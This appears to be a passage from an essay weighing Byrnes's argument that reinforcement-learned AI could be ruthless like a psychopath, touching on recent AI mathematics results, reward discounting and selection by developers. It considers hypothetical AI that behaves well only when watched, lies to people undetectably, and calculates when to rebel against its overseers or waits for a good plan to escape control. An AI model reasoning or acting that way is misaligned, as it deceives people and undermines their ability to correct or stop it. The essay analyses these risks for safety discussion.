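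Humans are some evidence for the optimists, since they pursue long-term goals and invent new fields while mostly remaining capable of sympathy. Byrnes would answer that they stay sympathetic because evolution gave them social instincts that keep working throughout their lives. Continued character training might have the same effect on an AI, but nobody has tested it for close to as long as he has in mind.

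### Have language models gone beyond human data?

Byrnes made his argument in February 2026, and language models have since produced results that they could not have copied from humans. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the best AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, dozens of which have been solved in a few months by AI or by people with heavy AI help.

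The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and announced the result on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Progress was quick. Claude could not yet settle the hypothesis when Anthropic announced an earlier result that the model had found while working on it.

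These results refute any claim that language models can only repeat or slightly extend what people have already done, but they do not refute Byrnes's narrower claim. Frank (2026) points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people gave the AI systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge also guided the search for his proof from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

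Mathematicians also do more than prove theorems. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI raises their own productivity by only about 50 per cent, because it is good at some parts of the work and still bad at others. None of this resembles centuries of new science in a sealed box. But Byrnes's premise looks less safe than it did in February, because the gap between solving the hardest problems in a field and founding a new one may be small.

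The implications for ruthlessness depend on whether the models relied mainly on imitation or reinforcement learning, which the proofs alone cannot show. If imitation was enough, it can take an AI much further than Byrnes supposed, and a superintelligence might keep the kindness it learned from people. If reinforcement learning was mainly responsible, Byrnes underestimated how much it contributed, but the models have moved towards the kind of search he fears.

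Search is also unusually harmless in mathematics. A program that will do anything to find a valid proof has no reason to deceive anyone if it can only write mathematics and a computer checks every line. Byrnes does not object to ruthless AI that plays chess or designs chips. A model might therefore become superhuman through search in such fields and still treat people as it learned to from human writing. His argument is stronger for an AI that runs a company, because lying to people can help it reach its goal.

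### Patience

Psychopaths often fail because they are impulsive. But even in people, callousness and impulsiveness overlap only partly, and nothing in Byrnes's argument implies that an uncaring AI would be impulsive. Such an AI would also not need Damasio's bodily markers, since a planning program can include distant losses in its calculations.

Many reinforcement learning systems value a reward of size A after a delay of D steps at

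V = A × γ^D

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With one step a day and γ at 0.999, $100 in a month is worth about $97 today, so the agent will wait for it rather than take $70 now. At 0.98 it is worth about $55, and the agent will take the $70. In either case it would make the same choice a year ahead, because a longer wait shrinks both sums in the same proportion. It can be impatient, but it will not plan to wait and then change its mind, as the man with the high discount rate did. If psychopaths are the model, people will probably underestimate how well an uncaring AI could carry out a long plan.

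### Selection for success

Prison studies overrepresent psychopaths whose plans went wrong, whereas AI developers discard systems that fail and keep those that succeed. If customers want AI that can run a business for years, developers will train for the long-term competence that many psychopaths lack. This too makes psychopaths a falsely reassuring guide to what an uncaring AI could do.

Selection can also work against callousness. Nobody chose which psychopaths would be born, but developers can reject a model if they detect that it treats people badly. If a callous model behaves well whenever someone is watching, training may favour it over one that is openly callous, just as a charming manipulator may get through an interview that a rude one would fail.

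### Living among equals

Psychopaths live among people of roughly equal power, who can avoid them, fire them or lock them up. Cheating someone they deal with regularly usually leaves them worse off. An AI much more powerful than people might have nothing to fear from anyone it cheated, so exploiting people may not work out as badly for it as it does for psychopaths.

Byrnes worries that even ordinary decency may depend on this balance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might find lies that nobody could ever catch. But he also notices that he dislikes lying even when the listener would not mind, and that he openly disagrees with people even when he knows they will think less of him for it. Pride in being honest seems to motivate him more than fear of discovery. He concludes that such motives can survive a great imbalance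 of power, but only if the mind develops them in the right way.

A reader of Byrnes's notes suggests that caution could restrain an AI that has no such pride. Suppose it can cooperate with people, with a 95 per cent chance of getting 10 units of resources, or rebel and perhaps get a million. It gets nothing if its choice fails. An agent that simply maximises its expected resources will rebel if the chance of success is better than about 1 in 100,000. A cautious agent might instead value x units at

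u(x) = 1 - e^(-x/2)

It then values 10 units at 0.993 and a million at almost exactly 1, so it will rebel only if its chance of success is above about 94 per cent.

Psychopaths are often bold or reckless, so they are a poor guide to a cautious agent that does not care about others. Such an agent would behave well as long as people had a reasonable chance of stopping it. People currently have more control over AI systems than over psychopaths, because developers can copy a model, test it thousands of times, retrain it or switch it off. But an agent can be cautious without caring about others, and Byrnes warns that a ruthless AI afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.
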